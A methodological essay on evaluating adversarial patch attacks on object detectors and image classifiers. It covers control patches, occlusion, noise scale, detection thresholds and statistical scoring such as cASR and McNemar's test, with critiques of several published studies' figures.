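Bagley and colleagues present their physical results as curves. Their own patches usually lowered the score more than the patch by Thys and colleagues, across most distances and angles. As distance increased, scores fell even when the screen showed noise or no patch, and the adversarial patches tended to lose some of their effect. Some curves also had large spikes that did not fit the trend. A control reading taken at 2 metres therefore cannot replace one at 9 metres. In tests with real people, they chose not to compare scores frame by frame because the people's poses matched only approximately.

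They also tested the patches digitally and reported AP. Like Thys and colleagues, they used each detector's own output on clean images as the ground truth, so the clean AP is always 100%. SPAP-2 is their best patch against YOLOv2, the model they optimised it on. The last column gives the AP drop under noise as a share of the drop under SPAP-2.

| Detector | Random noise | Patch by Thys and colleagues | SPAP-2 | Share also lost with noise |
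|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.23 | 24.97 | 16.28 | 9% |
| YOLOv5s | 93.75 | 33.25 | 44.20 | 11% |
| YOLOv5x | 88.40 | 80.65 | 77.83 | 52% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54 | 72.55 | 71.11 | 19% |
| DETR | 77.68 | 51.22 | 50.61 | 45% |

With SPAP-2, the result on YOLOv5x, the largest YOLOv5 model tested, drops from 100% to 77.83%, but a noise patch causes about half of that drop. SPAP-2 therefore transfers to YOLOv5x less well than the full drop suggests.

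Even in a controlled room, conditions can change during a session because a screen warms up, daylight leaks in, or a tripod settles. Suppose such a change lowers the model's confidence by 0.01 per minute. If the experimenter films the control for ten minutes and then the adversarial patch for ten minutes, the adversarial readings will average 0.10 lower, even if the two patches are equally harmful.

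Interleaving the recordings prevents this. One good order is clean, control, adversarial, adversarial, control, clean, with equal time for each recording. Every condition then falls at the same average time, so a steady drift cancels out. Alternating between control and adversarial is less effective, because the adversarial recording always comes second. Changes that come and go, such as passing clouds, require many short rounds in shuffled order. Showing the patches on a screen makes this quick. With printed posters, a fixed frame helps return each one to the same position.

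### Why fine noise turns gray at a distance

Even under identical conditions, fine noise loses more contrast at a distance than an adversarial pattern with broad shapes. Bagley and colleagues point out that shrinking a patch or resizing an image in software also removes fine detail by blending neighbouring pixels.

If the values in a noise patch are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 255, their standard deviation is 255/√12, or about 74. If one camera pixel averages n by n patch pixels, the variance is divided by n², so the standard deviation falls to 74/n. With n = 8 it is about 9, and roughly 95% of the recorded values lie between 109 and 146, close to plain gray.

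An eightfold reduction in the patch's resolution is not extreme. A camera with a 60-degree field of view, 5 metres from a person, captures a scene about 5.8 metres wide. If the detector works on images 416 pixels wide, each pixel spans about 14 millimetres of the scene. A patch 40 centimetres and 240 pixels on each side has pixels about 1.7 millimetres wide, so each detector pixel covers roughly 8 by 8 patch pixels.

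The remedy is to use noise with blocks as coarse as the adversarial pattern. The table compares single-pixel noise with noise in 8-by-8-pixel blocks, where all pixels in a block share one value.

| Patch pixels per camera pixel | Standard deviation, single-pixel noise | Standard deviation, 8 × 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 74 | 74 |
| 2 × 2 | 37 | 74 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 74 |
| 8 × 8 | 9 | 74 |
| 16 × 16 | 5 | 37 |

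These figures are for camera pixels that line up with the blocks. When they don't line up, some pixels mix neighbouring blocks. If the pixels and blocks are the same size but randomly aligned, the noise loses about a third of its contrast on average.

To choose the block size, the experimenter can shift a copy of the adversarial patch sideways and measure how strongly its pixel values correlate with the original. For noise in blocks of side b, the correlation at a shift of s pixels is 1 − s/b, which reaches one half when s is b/2. So if the adversarial patch's correlation falls to one half at a shift of 6 pixels, blocks 12 pixels wide are a sensible match. As a final check, the experimenter can shrink both patches to the size they will have in the image and compare their standard deviations.

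Block noise has hard edges that the adversarial pattern may lack. Perlin noise, a computer graphics method for generating smooth random textures, avoids these edges. *Guessing Smart* (2018) uses it to make attacks on image classifiers more efficient, on the hypothesis that coarse patterns are more likely to succeed than fine ones. If that is right, a coarse control may itself harm the model's performance, which would lower K and make the estimate of the adversarial effect more conservative.

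Bagley and colleagues used a patch of random pixels as their noise baseline, and it probably lost much of its contrast at the longer distances. They built their adversarial patches from flat regions of colour to prevent this loss. At 9 metres, their noise control may therefore have amounted to a second plain control.

### Pasted patches and printed patches

Pasting the control into the photographs with software is less work than printing it, but *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) shows how much a pasted patch can differ from a printed one. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs per object. Each patch was meant to make a classifier give a particular wrong label.

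Each photograph of a printed patch was matched with two artificial images made from the camera's estimated position. One was an overlay, made by warping the flat patch to fit the view and pasting it onto an image of the scene. The other came from AdvScene, which reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and embeds the patch in the object's surface. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

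| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 50.02 | 58.55 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 57.66 | 31.71 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 59.85 | 0.00 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 44.47 | 63.74 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 47.19 | 53.40 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89 | 55.60 | 61.63 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70 | 13.89 | 42.17 |
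| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24 | 8.33 | 34.79 |
| All | All | 45.26 | 51.72 | 45.96 |

The overlay predicted success in 59.85% of cases at distances under 1 metre and angles beyond 45 degrees, while the printed patch succeeded in 0.19%. Yuan and Zhang attribute this error to the overlay keeping too much of the patch's front-facing appearance. The overall averages, 51.72% and 45.26%, hide the size of the error because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The overlay underestimated success in six of the eight combinations of distance and angle.

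AdvScene was much more accurate up to 3 metres but overestimated success beyond that. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction matter more when the object occupies fewer pixels. They treat the comparison with real photographs as a calibration and rely mainly on results at the near and middle distances.

A flat board turned 60 degrees away from the camera shows only half its width, so a control patch overlaid any wider than that hides too much of the person. K is then too low, and so is the estimated adversarial effect. The control for an attack printed on paper should therefore also be printed.

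The control also needs to match the attack's combination of distance and angle. At angles beyond 45 degrees, the printed patch almost never worked at under 1 metre but succeeded in 66.89% of photographs at 1 to 3 metres, its highest success rate. In a larger set of reconstructed scenes, Yuan and Zhang found that turning the camera, changing its distance or zoom, and moving the object within the picture all clearly altered success, while tilting the camera sideways mattered less. In driving scenes, turning left could have a different effect from turning right, so a control filmed 30 degrees to the left does not match an attack filmed 30 degrees to the right.

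Difficult viewpoints cause failures even without a patch. For attacks that aim to make a detector miss an object or a classifier abandon the correct label, Yuan and Zhang therefore report an "attack gain":

AG(B) = ASR_adv(B) − ASR_benign(B)

B is a set of viewing conditions, such as one range of distances and angles. ASR_adv is the share of images in B on which the model fails with the adversarial patch, and ASR_benign is the share on which it fails with no patch. Subtracting ASR_benign from ASR_adv removes failures due to distance or an awkward angle, but not those due to occlusion, because nothing covers the object in the benign images.

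Suppose a detector misses a distant sign in 30% of images without a patch, 45% with a gray patch and 80% with an adversarial one. The attack gain is 50 percentage points, of which 15 come from covering the sign. Yuan and Zhang describe attack gain as isolating the additional failure caused by the patch. It does so for the patch as a whole, but it doesn't separate the pattern's effect from that of covering the object. Their default patch covers 20% of the object, enough for occlusion to matter. A gray patch embedded in the same reconstruction and rendered from the same viewpoints would supply the missing control.

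### Keeping the patch off the object

Another design avoids occlusion by placing the patch where it covers none of the object. Karmon and colleagues used square patches of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of a 299 by 299 image, and placed them near the corners, where they were least likely to touch the main object. They made 14 patches, each targeting a different wrong label, and pasted every one into the bottom right corner of 100 new images. With patches limited to valid colours, the classifier Inception v3 ranked the target label first in 74.1% of cases and no longer ranked its original label first in 78.9%.

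Hiding 2% of an image in one corner is unlikely to explain such rates, but a corner may still contain part of the object, and Karmon and colleagues ran no control patch to check. Many of their patches also resembled small versions of the target class, so an ordinary picture of that class at the same size would have been a useful control.

In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) ran controls. They put a 100 by 100 pixel patch in the top left corner of 416 by 416 pixel images, and kept only images in which no object of the attacked class overlapped the patch. They also ignored false detections on the patch itself, which could have lowered mAP without hiding any real object.

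| Patch in the corner | YOLOv2 mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 76.04% |
| White | 76.33% |
| Random noise | 76.20% |
| Picture from another context | 75.93% |
| Adversarial | 55.42% |

The controls stayed within 0.3 points of the clean result, so practically all of the 20.6-point loss is adversarial. Patches placed off the object still need a control, because a patch close to an object can cover surroundings that the detector relies on.

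This design can only test whether a patch influences the model from a distance. Saha and colleagues changed YOLOv2 so that each of its outputs depended on a smaller part of the image. A corner patch then had no effect on the detector's mAP, which was 59.55% without the patch and 59.57% with it. But a patch worn on someone's chest would still lie within the area the detector uses to find that person. The change also lowered mAP on clean images by about 17 points.

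A patch's influence also weakens with distance. Lee and Kolter found that their printed patch had less effect on objects farther away. When they placed it at the side of the scene, they had to enlarge it, and even then it did not suppress the most confident detections. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) put printed patches directly under a traffic light, where an attacker could plausibly hang a poster. A patch 45 centimetres wide stopped suppressing red-light detections as the camera moved away, while patches of 60 and 75 centimetres worked about equally well at every distance tested. If a patch placed off the object fails, it may therefore be only because the patch was too small or too far away.

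A patch's success beside an object also doesn't predict how well it works on the object. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tested the same patches, at the same physical size, on an object that a robot handled and at three places on the table. Across five robot-control models, placing the patch on the object lowered task success by 24.50 to 44.50 percentage points more than placing it at the most harmful spot on the table. That extra loss could come from the pattern being closer to the object or from the patch covering part of it, and only a control patch on the object can separate the two. Woo and Lee found that patches around the car were stronger in digital images, but the patch on the roof was stronger once they had printed both.

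## Judging a single object by the confidence margin

When an experimenter tests one object in front of one camera, the evidence against the pattern is that object's adversarial effect, K − A, also called the confidence margin. (For classifiers, "margin" can also mean a different quantity, the gap between the two highest class scores.) A margin of 0.60 is strong evidence and 0.02 is weak, so the experimenter has to set a threshold somewhere between them.

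### The 0.3 rule

Schack and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3. Their scene was a fixed indoor arrangement of a bottle, a cup, a small potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They filmed it with a webcam at a fixed exposure time and ran YOLOv5 on the video. They made the patch with a method from Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023), *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, and printed it on ordinary paper. They attacked each object separately.

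In one test they varied the side of the patch from 4 to 16 centimetres, which multiplies its area by 16. They checked the results with a control patch of random noise and counted a reading as valid if

K − A ≥ 0.3

and otherwise took the object to be too covered for the detector to recognise, whatever the patch showed. They give no reason for choosing 0.3. The table shows their mean confidence under the adversarial patch, with their clean readings in the top row.

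| Patch | Person | Plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | 0.814 | 0.670 | 0.915 |
| 4 × 4 cm | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.874 |
| 7 × 7 cm | 0.166 | 0.52 | 0.003 | 0.86 |
| 11 × 11 cm | 0 | 0.457 | 0 | 0.088 |
| 16 × 16 cm | 0 | N/A | N/A | 0 |

The two N/A cells are the readings that failed the rule. Those failures are plausible, since a 16 cm square is much wider than an ordinary bottle and could cover most of a small plant.

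Schack and colleagues do not publish the control readings for these or any other cells. They also do not state how many frames each average covers or which detection threshold they used. The rule appears only in the appendix to the longer version of their study. In a shorter workshop version, they leave out the patches that overlap objects.

### Testing the rule on its own numbers

Even without the control readings, a reader can add 0.3 to each adversarial reading to find the lowest control reading that would satisfy the rule.

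| Patch | Person | Plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 cm | 0.98 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.174 |
| 7 × 7 cm | 0.466 | 0.82 | 0.303 | 1.16 |
| 11 × 11 cm | 0.30 | 0.757 | 0.30 | 0.388 |
| 16 × 16 cm | 0.30 | – | – | 0.30 |

Confidence cannot exceed 1, so three of these cells could not have passed: the plant at 4 cm and the racket at 4 and 7 cm. Another three, the person and the bottle at 4 cm and the plant at 7 cm, could pass only with a control reading above the mean for the uncovered object. This is unlikely but possible, because McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser's noise patch lowered mean confidence by less than 0.010, so ordinary variation between frames could put a control reading just above that mean. The plant at 7 cm would need a reading only 0.006 above it, but for the person at 4 cm, noise would have to raise confidence from 0.70 to 0.98.

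So six of the 14 reported cells either fail the rule or would need a control reading above the clean mean. Yet Schack and colleagues write that they verified every recorded value with the control. Perhaps they ran the control only where confidence had clearly fallen. That would have been reasonable, because the 4 cm patch lowered the plant's confidence by only 0.014.

The wording of the rule is still a problem for anyone who wants to reuse it, because it counts any margin near zero as "too much of the object is covered". The margin can be near zero because a large patch hid the object, so that K and A are both close to 0, or because a small patch did nothing, so that both are close to the clean reading.

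### Using both differences

Looking at the occlusion effect, C − K, alongside the margin fixes this problem. The readings in this table are invented, and "large" means above a limit the experimenter chose before the test.

| Clean − control | Control − adversarial | Example (C, K, A) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 | The patch had no clear effect, and the object was visible enough to test it |
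| Small | Large | 0.70, 0.65, 0.17 | The pattern caused most of the drop |
| Large | Large | 0.90, 0.55, 0.10 | Covering the object and the pattern both lowered confidence |
| Large | Small, and K still high | 0.90, 0.55, 0.50 | Covering the object caused most of the drop, and the pattern added little |
| Large | Small, and K near 0 | 0.67, 0.05, 0.00 | The object was too hidden to test the pattern |
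| Any | Clearly negative | 0.80, 0.40, 0.65 | The control did more harm than the attack, so the test needs another control |

The two rows with a large occlusion effect and a small margin should be read differently, because the margin can never be larger than K. If the control leaves a confidence of 0.55, a strong pattern could have produced a much larger margin, so the small one suggests that the pattern is weak. If the control leaves 0.05, even a perfect attack would produce a margin of only 0.05, so the experimenter should try a smaller patch, which leaves more of the object in view.

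The model's confidence in the object without a patch also has to be high enough. YOLOv5 gave the unpatched vase a mean confidence of only 0.141, and Schack and colleagues dropped the vase from further tests. No pattern could have passed a limit of 0.3 on the vase unless the control had raised its confidence.

Schack and colleagues' control readings are missing, but Shrestha and colleagues published all three conditions for the same type of patch. They tested it digitally on photographs taken by drones, with each patch scaled to 30% of the object's box and random noise as the control. Their figures are average precision for a whole class, not readings for a single object. These are the results for the small version of YOLOv5, which they had first trained on a general set of photographs:

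| Class | Clean | Noise | Adversarial | Clean − control | Control − adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Car | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Bus | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Truck | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from the effectiveness of the adversarial patch and not necessarily from occlusion. This is right for people and cars, but for buses and trucks, noise alone accounts for 71% and 74% of the loss.

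A limit of 0.3 would reject both the bus and the truck results, but the pattern still had an effect. It removed 79% of the precision that the noise patch had left for trucks. The noise patch had left only 0.14, so these results are weak evidence of how strong the pattern would be on a truck that the detector could still find reliably.

### Scores below the detection threshold

A margin can also be wrong because the detector did not report one of the scores. If an object's confidence falls below the detection threshold, the detector leaves the object out of its output, and statisticians call the missing score censored. An experimenter who enters 0 for that score records a value the model never produced.

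*Loading YOLOv5 from PyTorch Hub*, a guide from YOLOv5's developer, Ultralytics, gives a confidence threshold of 0.25, which users can change. Suppose the true confidence is 0.40 under the control patch and 0.24 under the adversarial one. The true margin is 0.16, which should fail the 0.3 rule. With a threshold of 0.25, however, the experimenter records the 0.24 as 0, so the margin appears to be 0.40 and the result passes.

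Other tools and studies use other thresholds. *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of photographs of printed patches, uses 0.30 because it is standard for models in TensorFlow's object detection library. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, uses 0.5 in its evaluation. PyTorch's page on YOLOv5 gives a command with a threshold of 0.001 for measuring accuracy on a standard set of images. The same two scores give a different margin under each:

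| Threshold | Recorded control | Recorded adversarial | Recorded margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Censoring can therefore inflate a margin or erase it. If the adversarial reading is 0, any control reading of at least 0.30 satisfies the 0.3 rule. But with a threshold of 0.25, the true adversarial confidence could be just under 0.25, making the true margin as small as 0.05. In the size test by Schack and colleagues, four of the 14 readings are exactly 0 with a standard deviation of 0, which suggests that YOLOv5 did not report the object in any frame.

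Their other low readings look like a mixture of missed frames and weak detections. If a share p of the frames has confidence h and the experimenter enters 0 for the rest, then

mean = p·h and standard deviation = h·√(p(1 − p))

which gives

h = mean + (standard deviation)² / mean

For the person behind the 7 cm patch, the mean was 0.166 and the standard deviation 0.16, so h is about 0.32 and p about 52%. For the racket behind the 11 cm patch (0.088 and 0.139), h is about 0.31 and p about 29%. For the bottle behind the 7 cm patch (0.003 and 0.03), h is about 0.30 and p about 1%, although rounding makes this estimate very rough. Other distributions could have the same means and standard deviations, but a threshold of 0.25 would produce detections clustered around 0.3 and zeros in the remaining frames if the true confidence hovered near the threshold.

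If the threshold was 0.25, the missed frames could have had any confidence from 0 to 0.25, and the person's true mean lies between 0.17 and 0.29. Leaving out the missed frames would be worse, because the person's mean would then be 0.32 and the bottle's would rise from 0.003 to about 0.30, based on one frame in a hundred.

The remedy is to lower the threshold to about 0.001 for the measurement, whatever threshold the system uses in service. The detector will then return many faint boxes, and the experimenter must pick the one that belongs to the object. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) does this for cars in overhead images. It sets the objectness threshold close to zero and, for each car found in the clean image, takes the box with the highest objectness among those that overlap it enough. If the camera is fixed and the object is still, the experimenter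 can use the box from the clean recording for every frame.

The experimenter should also follow the score for one class throughout. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested patches meant to hide a vase, and YOLOv2 often reported a "bottle" even without an adversarial patch. If the highest score for any class had been used, a missed vase could have counted as a confident detection.

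For commercial systems that don't let users change the threshold, the margin is best given as a range. If the control reading is 0.40 and the detector misses the object with the adversarial patch at a threshold of 0.25, the margin is between 0.15 and 0.40. Reporting how often the detector found the object, along with the average confidence, also helps. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* did this for recordings with no patch, a white patch and several adversarial patches. The study warns against ranking patches by the number of detections alone, because that number does not account for how well the model performs without an attack.

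### How large the margin should be

A margin has to be larger than the differences that appear when nothing has changed, which can be considerable. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) ran several detectors on video of largely static road scenes. The number of objects they found varied noticeably from frame to frame, and two versions of YOLOv5 fluctuated more than EfficientDet, a heavier detector. *COVTrack++* (2026) describes the same problem with confidence scores, where an object may score high in one frame and low in the next though it looks almost identical in both.

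Standard deviations reached 0.16 in the size test by Schack and colleagues and 0.20 in their tests with coloured light. The spread was largest where the detector kept losing and finding the object. Suppose two patches are equally harmful, and under each of them the detector's confidence is 0.32 in half the frames and 0 in the rest. An experimenter who compares one frame of each will see a margin of 0.32 a quarter of the time and, using the 0.3 rule, will wrongly attribute an effect to the pattern.

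Software that smooths over such gaps should be off during the test. *Albireo* retains a confirmed object for up to two consecutive frames without a new detection if its last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5, and *COVTrack++* restores weak detections that match a confident one in the previous frame. Both are useful in a working system, but in a patch test they would hide some of the failures the experimenter is trying to count.

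Averaging over many frames helps less than their number suggests, because neighbouring frames are so alike. If the correlation between one frame and the next is ρ, and it fades at a constant rate over time, then n frames carry about as much information as

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames. With a correlation of 0.95, they are worth about eight. If the standard deviation is 0.16 under both patches, treating all 300 frames as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.03 around the margin. The realistic interval is about ±0.16, so a measured margin of 0.30 could mean anything from 0.14 to 0.46.

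Filming for longer reduces this error but does not reveal errors that stay the same throughout a recording, such as a patch that sits a centimetre too low. Schack and colleagues' tables give some idea of how much results differ between sessions. They list the person with a 7 cm patch at 0.192 in one table and 0.166 in another, and the racket with an 11 cm patch at 0.134 and 0.088, apparently under the same conditions.

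The experimenter can measure this variation directly by filming the control patch in several separate takes, removing it and putting it back each time, and comparing the average confidence in each take. Suppose these averages have a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two takes then has a standard deviation of 0.07, and a margin below 0.14 could easily be chance. Averaging five takes of each patch lowers that limit to 0.06. If the adversarial readings vary more than the control readings, as they often will near the detection threshold, the adversarial patch needs repeated takes too.

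This gives the smallest margin that the experiment can detect, which may be smaller than any margin that matters. The smallest margin that matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone studying how a pattern acts on a model may care about a fall of 0.05, while the operator of a camera that reports people at 0.5 or above may not care about a fall from 0.90 to 0.80. The experimenter can reasonably require the whole interval around the margin, not only its middle, to lie above the smallest effect that matters, and should fix that value before seeing the adversarial readings.

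#### Why 0.3 means different things along the scale

A fixed limit is also weak because the same difference in confidence, measured in odds, can be a modest change in one part of the scale and a large one in another. A confidence of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 (0.90/0.10), and 0.60 to odds of 1.5 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(c/(1 − c)) for a confidence c.

| Control | Adversarial | Margin | Odds fall by a factor of | Fall in log-odds |
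|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 44 | 3.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 10 | 2.3 |

Many models compute an unbounded number and then convert it to a confidence between 0 and 1. Log-odds reverse that conversion, so they better indicate how strongly a patch has affected the model. For YOLOv5 they do so only approximately, because its confidence is the product of an objectness score and a class score. Log-odds are also undefined at a confidence of 0, so they cannot be used for censored readings.

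Of the falls in the table, only the one from 0.65 to 0.35 makes the detector lose the object at a detection threshold of 0.5, even though it is the smallest in log-odds.

A ratio is another alternative to a fixed difference. For their printed patches, Woo and Lee compared the average objectness score in frames with the patch to the average in frames without it. That comparison includes the effect of covering the car, but dividing the adversarial reading by the control reading would remove it. The fall from 0.90 to 0.60 leaves 67% of the confidence, and the fall from 0.35 to 0.05 leaves 14%. Ratios can be used to compare objects with different control readings, but they become unstable when the control reading is close to 0, where a change from 0.02 to 0.01 halves the confidence but means very little.

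For a single object, it is best to report C, K and A themselves, along with the number of takes and the spread across them, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

### Filtering readings or estimating an effect

Schack and colleagues used the margin as a filter, keeping readings that passed in the table and replacing those that failed with N/A. The margin can also be used to estimate how much harm the pattern did, in which case every reading counts, including those near zero. Filtering by the margin and then averaging the remaining readings causes problems.

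If five objects have true margins of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, their average margin is 0.27. Keeping only those above a limit of 0.3 leaves the last two and raises the average to 0.50. The three discarded objects may have been visible enough to test but little affected by the pattern, and such results should count in measuring how well the attack works.

Measurement error adds to the bias, because the filter favours readings that chance has pushed upwards. If the true margin is μ and the measured margin varies around it normally with a standard deviation of σ, the average of the measurements that reach a limit c is

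μ + σ·φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (c − μ)/σ

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the share of the curve that lies below z. With σ = 0.15, as short recordings might give, and c = 0.3, the results are:

| True margin | Share of measurements kept | Average of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 25% | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 91% | 0.53 |

Filtering makes a weak effect of 0.20 appear almost twice as large. A pattern with no effect and a pattern with a weak one then look nearly the same, at 0.36 and 0.39. Filtering barely changes a strong effect, so it distorts the results most when the experimenter most needs an accurate number.

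Applying the 0.3 rule strictly would also have distorted the size test. The four readings at 7 cm average 0.39. The plant and the racket would very probably have failed the rule, and without them the average falls to 0.08. The 7 cm patch would then look like a nearly perfect attack, although the racket's confidence hardly changed. The rule would probably also exclude all four readings at 4 cm, which are the evidence that a patch can be too small to work.

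The experimenter still needs to filter out objects that are too hidden, but the filter should not depend on the adversarial reading. The experimenter can set a minimum for the clean and control readings, such as 0.5 for both, and keep every object that meets both limits. Liang and colleagues similarly select whole images by the control result.

A smaller bias remains if the same control reading is used both to decide whether to keep an object and to calculate K − A. Some objects that barely reach the minimum will have had a high control reading by luck, so their margins will be too large. Filming the control twice solves this, because one recording can be used to select objects and the other to measure K.

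## Scoring many images against the control

To measure how often a patch works, experimenters test it on many images and count the model's failures. They record only whether the model still finds the object or gives the right label, so they don't need a limit on the confidence margin such as the 0.3 rule. But the model also fails on some images with the control patch, and experimenters can allow for this in several ways.

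### Four scores from the same images

Suppose an experimenter runs a detector on 100 photographs of people, first with a gray patch and then with an adversarial patch in the same place. The detector misses 40 people with the gray patch and 70 with the adversarial patch, including 35 people it misses both times.

| | Missed behind adversarial | Found behind adversarial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed behind gray | 35 | 5 | 40 |
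| Found behind gray | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

These counts give four different scores:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attack success rate (ASR) | 70/100 | 70% |
| ASR minus control failure rate | 70% − 40% | 30 points |
| Relative difference: (ASR − control failure rate) / (1 − control failure rate) | 0.30/0.60 | 50% |
| Conditional attack success rate (cASR) | 35/60 | 58.3% |

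Raw ASR counts every failure, regardless of cause. Some studies first drop the images that the model gets wrong without a patch. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) does this for a classifier. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *InfraPatch*, do it for models that interpret infrared-style images. When they ask a model whether an image contains a giraffe, they count a success only if the patch changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Dropping these images removes the model's ordinary mistakes but not the effect of occlusion. If the detector in the example finds all 100 people without a patch, no images are dropped and the ASR is still 70%.

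Subtracting the control failure rate gives the additional share of people the detector misses when the adversarial patch replaces the gray one. Yuan and Zhang's attack gain is a similar subtraction, but it uses unpatched images instead of the control. Just as the confidence margin can't exceed K, the difference can't exceed the share of people the detector finds with the gray patch. If the gray patch hides 80% of people and the adversarial patch hides everyone, the difference is 20 points. The relative difference divides this by the 20% found with the gray patch, giving 100%.

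Liang and colleagues also object that subtraction can understate an attack, and propose cASR instead. They keep only the images on which the model succeeds behind gray, here called the gray survivors, and count how many of those fail under the adversarial patch:

cASR = (1/|G|) Σ f_i, summed over the images i in G

G is the set of gray survivors, and |G| is their number. For each image i, f_i is 1 if the model fails under the adversarial patch and 0 if it succeeds.

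### Why the relative difference is a lower bound

Let a be the number of images that fail only under the adversarial patch, g the number that fail only under gray, and n the number of gray survivors. Images that fail under both patches cancel out when the experimenter subtracts one failure count from the other, which leaves a − g. Therefore

relative difference = (a − g)/n

cASR = a/n

cASR − relative difference = g/n

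Because g cannot be negative, the relative difference is never larger than cASR. The two are equal only when g is 0, meaning that every image that fails with the gray patch also fails with the adversarial patch. In the example, five images fail with the gray patch but not with the adversarial patch, so the scores differ by 5/60, or 8.3 percentage points.

There is also an upper limit. The number a cannot exceed the total number of adversarial failures or the number of gray survivors, so

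cASR ≤ min(ASR, 1 − control failure rate) / (1 − control failure rate)

From the two failure rates alone, cASR in the example could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Thys and colleagues published recall for each patch but not how many people their detector missed with both the adversarial patch and the control, so their results also give only a range, though a narrower one. With noise as the control, cASR is between 69.6% and 84.4% for their best patch, and between 11.0% and 25.7% for the patch they optimised against the class score alone.

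The relative difference is much older than adversarial patches. Entomologists call it Abbott's formula, after *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide* (Abbott, 1925). Some treated insects would have died anyway, so the formula subtracts the untreated group's death rate from the treated group's and divides the result by the untreated group's survival rate. *Biopesticide Activity of Guayule Resin*, which tests a plant extract on insects and mites, uses the formula when 5% to 20% of the untreated group dies and discards the test when more than 20% dies. A gray patch that hides 40% of people from a detector would be far over that limit. Patch experiments have no such convention, but a high control failure rate should also make experimenters suspicious, because the remaining images may be unusually easy.

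An entomologist cannot know which of the treated insects would have lived without treatment. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study what an experimenter can infer in such cases. Applied to patches, their "probability of sufficiency" is the chance that a model that succeeds on an image with the gray patch would fail on it with the adversarial patch. They prove that the relative difference is the lowest value this probability can take given the two failure rates. The two are equal under "monotonicity", the assumption that the adversarial patch never prevents a failure that would occur with the gray patch.

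In a digital test, the experimenter doesn't need that assumption, because software can paste both patches into the same photograph and a can be counted directly. In a physical test, no two frames are quite the same, so the experimenter may have only the two failure rates and the range they allow.

### Testing the difference and giving its error

A statistical test should use the fact that both patches appeared in the same images. The 35 people missed behind both patches and the 25 found behind both don't help to show which patch is worse. That leaves 40 discordant pairs, of which 35 fail only under the adversarial patch and five only under gray. If the patches were equally harmful, each of these 40 images would be as likely to fail under one as under the other, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test compares the split with an even one:

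z = (a − g)/√(a + g) = (35 − 5)/√40 = 4.74

Chance would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about twice in a million experiments.

For small samples, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version. With m discordant pairs, of which the smaller group has k, it is

p = 2 · Σ C(m, x)/2^m − C(m, k)/2^m, with x running from 0 to k

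where C(m, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from m. (When the groups are equal, p has a slightly different formula.) The first part is the older exact test, and the second part makes it less cautious. In one of their medical examples, seven of 21 patients changed in one direction and one in the other. The exact test gives p = 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039. An attack that broke seven images and rescued one would get the same values, so the choice of test could decide whether the experimenter calls the result significant.

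Fagerland and colleagues compared the tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a significance level of 5%. The mid-p test never gave more than 5% false positives. They advise against the exact test, which never gave more than 3.7% but needed more pairs to detect a real difference. The choice seldom matters with hundreds of images.

McNemar's test shows whether ASR differs from the control failure rate. It doesn't give the precision of cASR, which has a standard error of

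√(cASR × (1 − cASR)/n) = √(0.583 × 0.417/60) = 0.064

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 46% to 71%. This formula uses only the 60 gray survivors, not all 100 images. To estimate a cASR near 50% to within 5 points, an experimenter needs about 385 survivors, or about 640 images if gray hides 40% of people.

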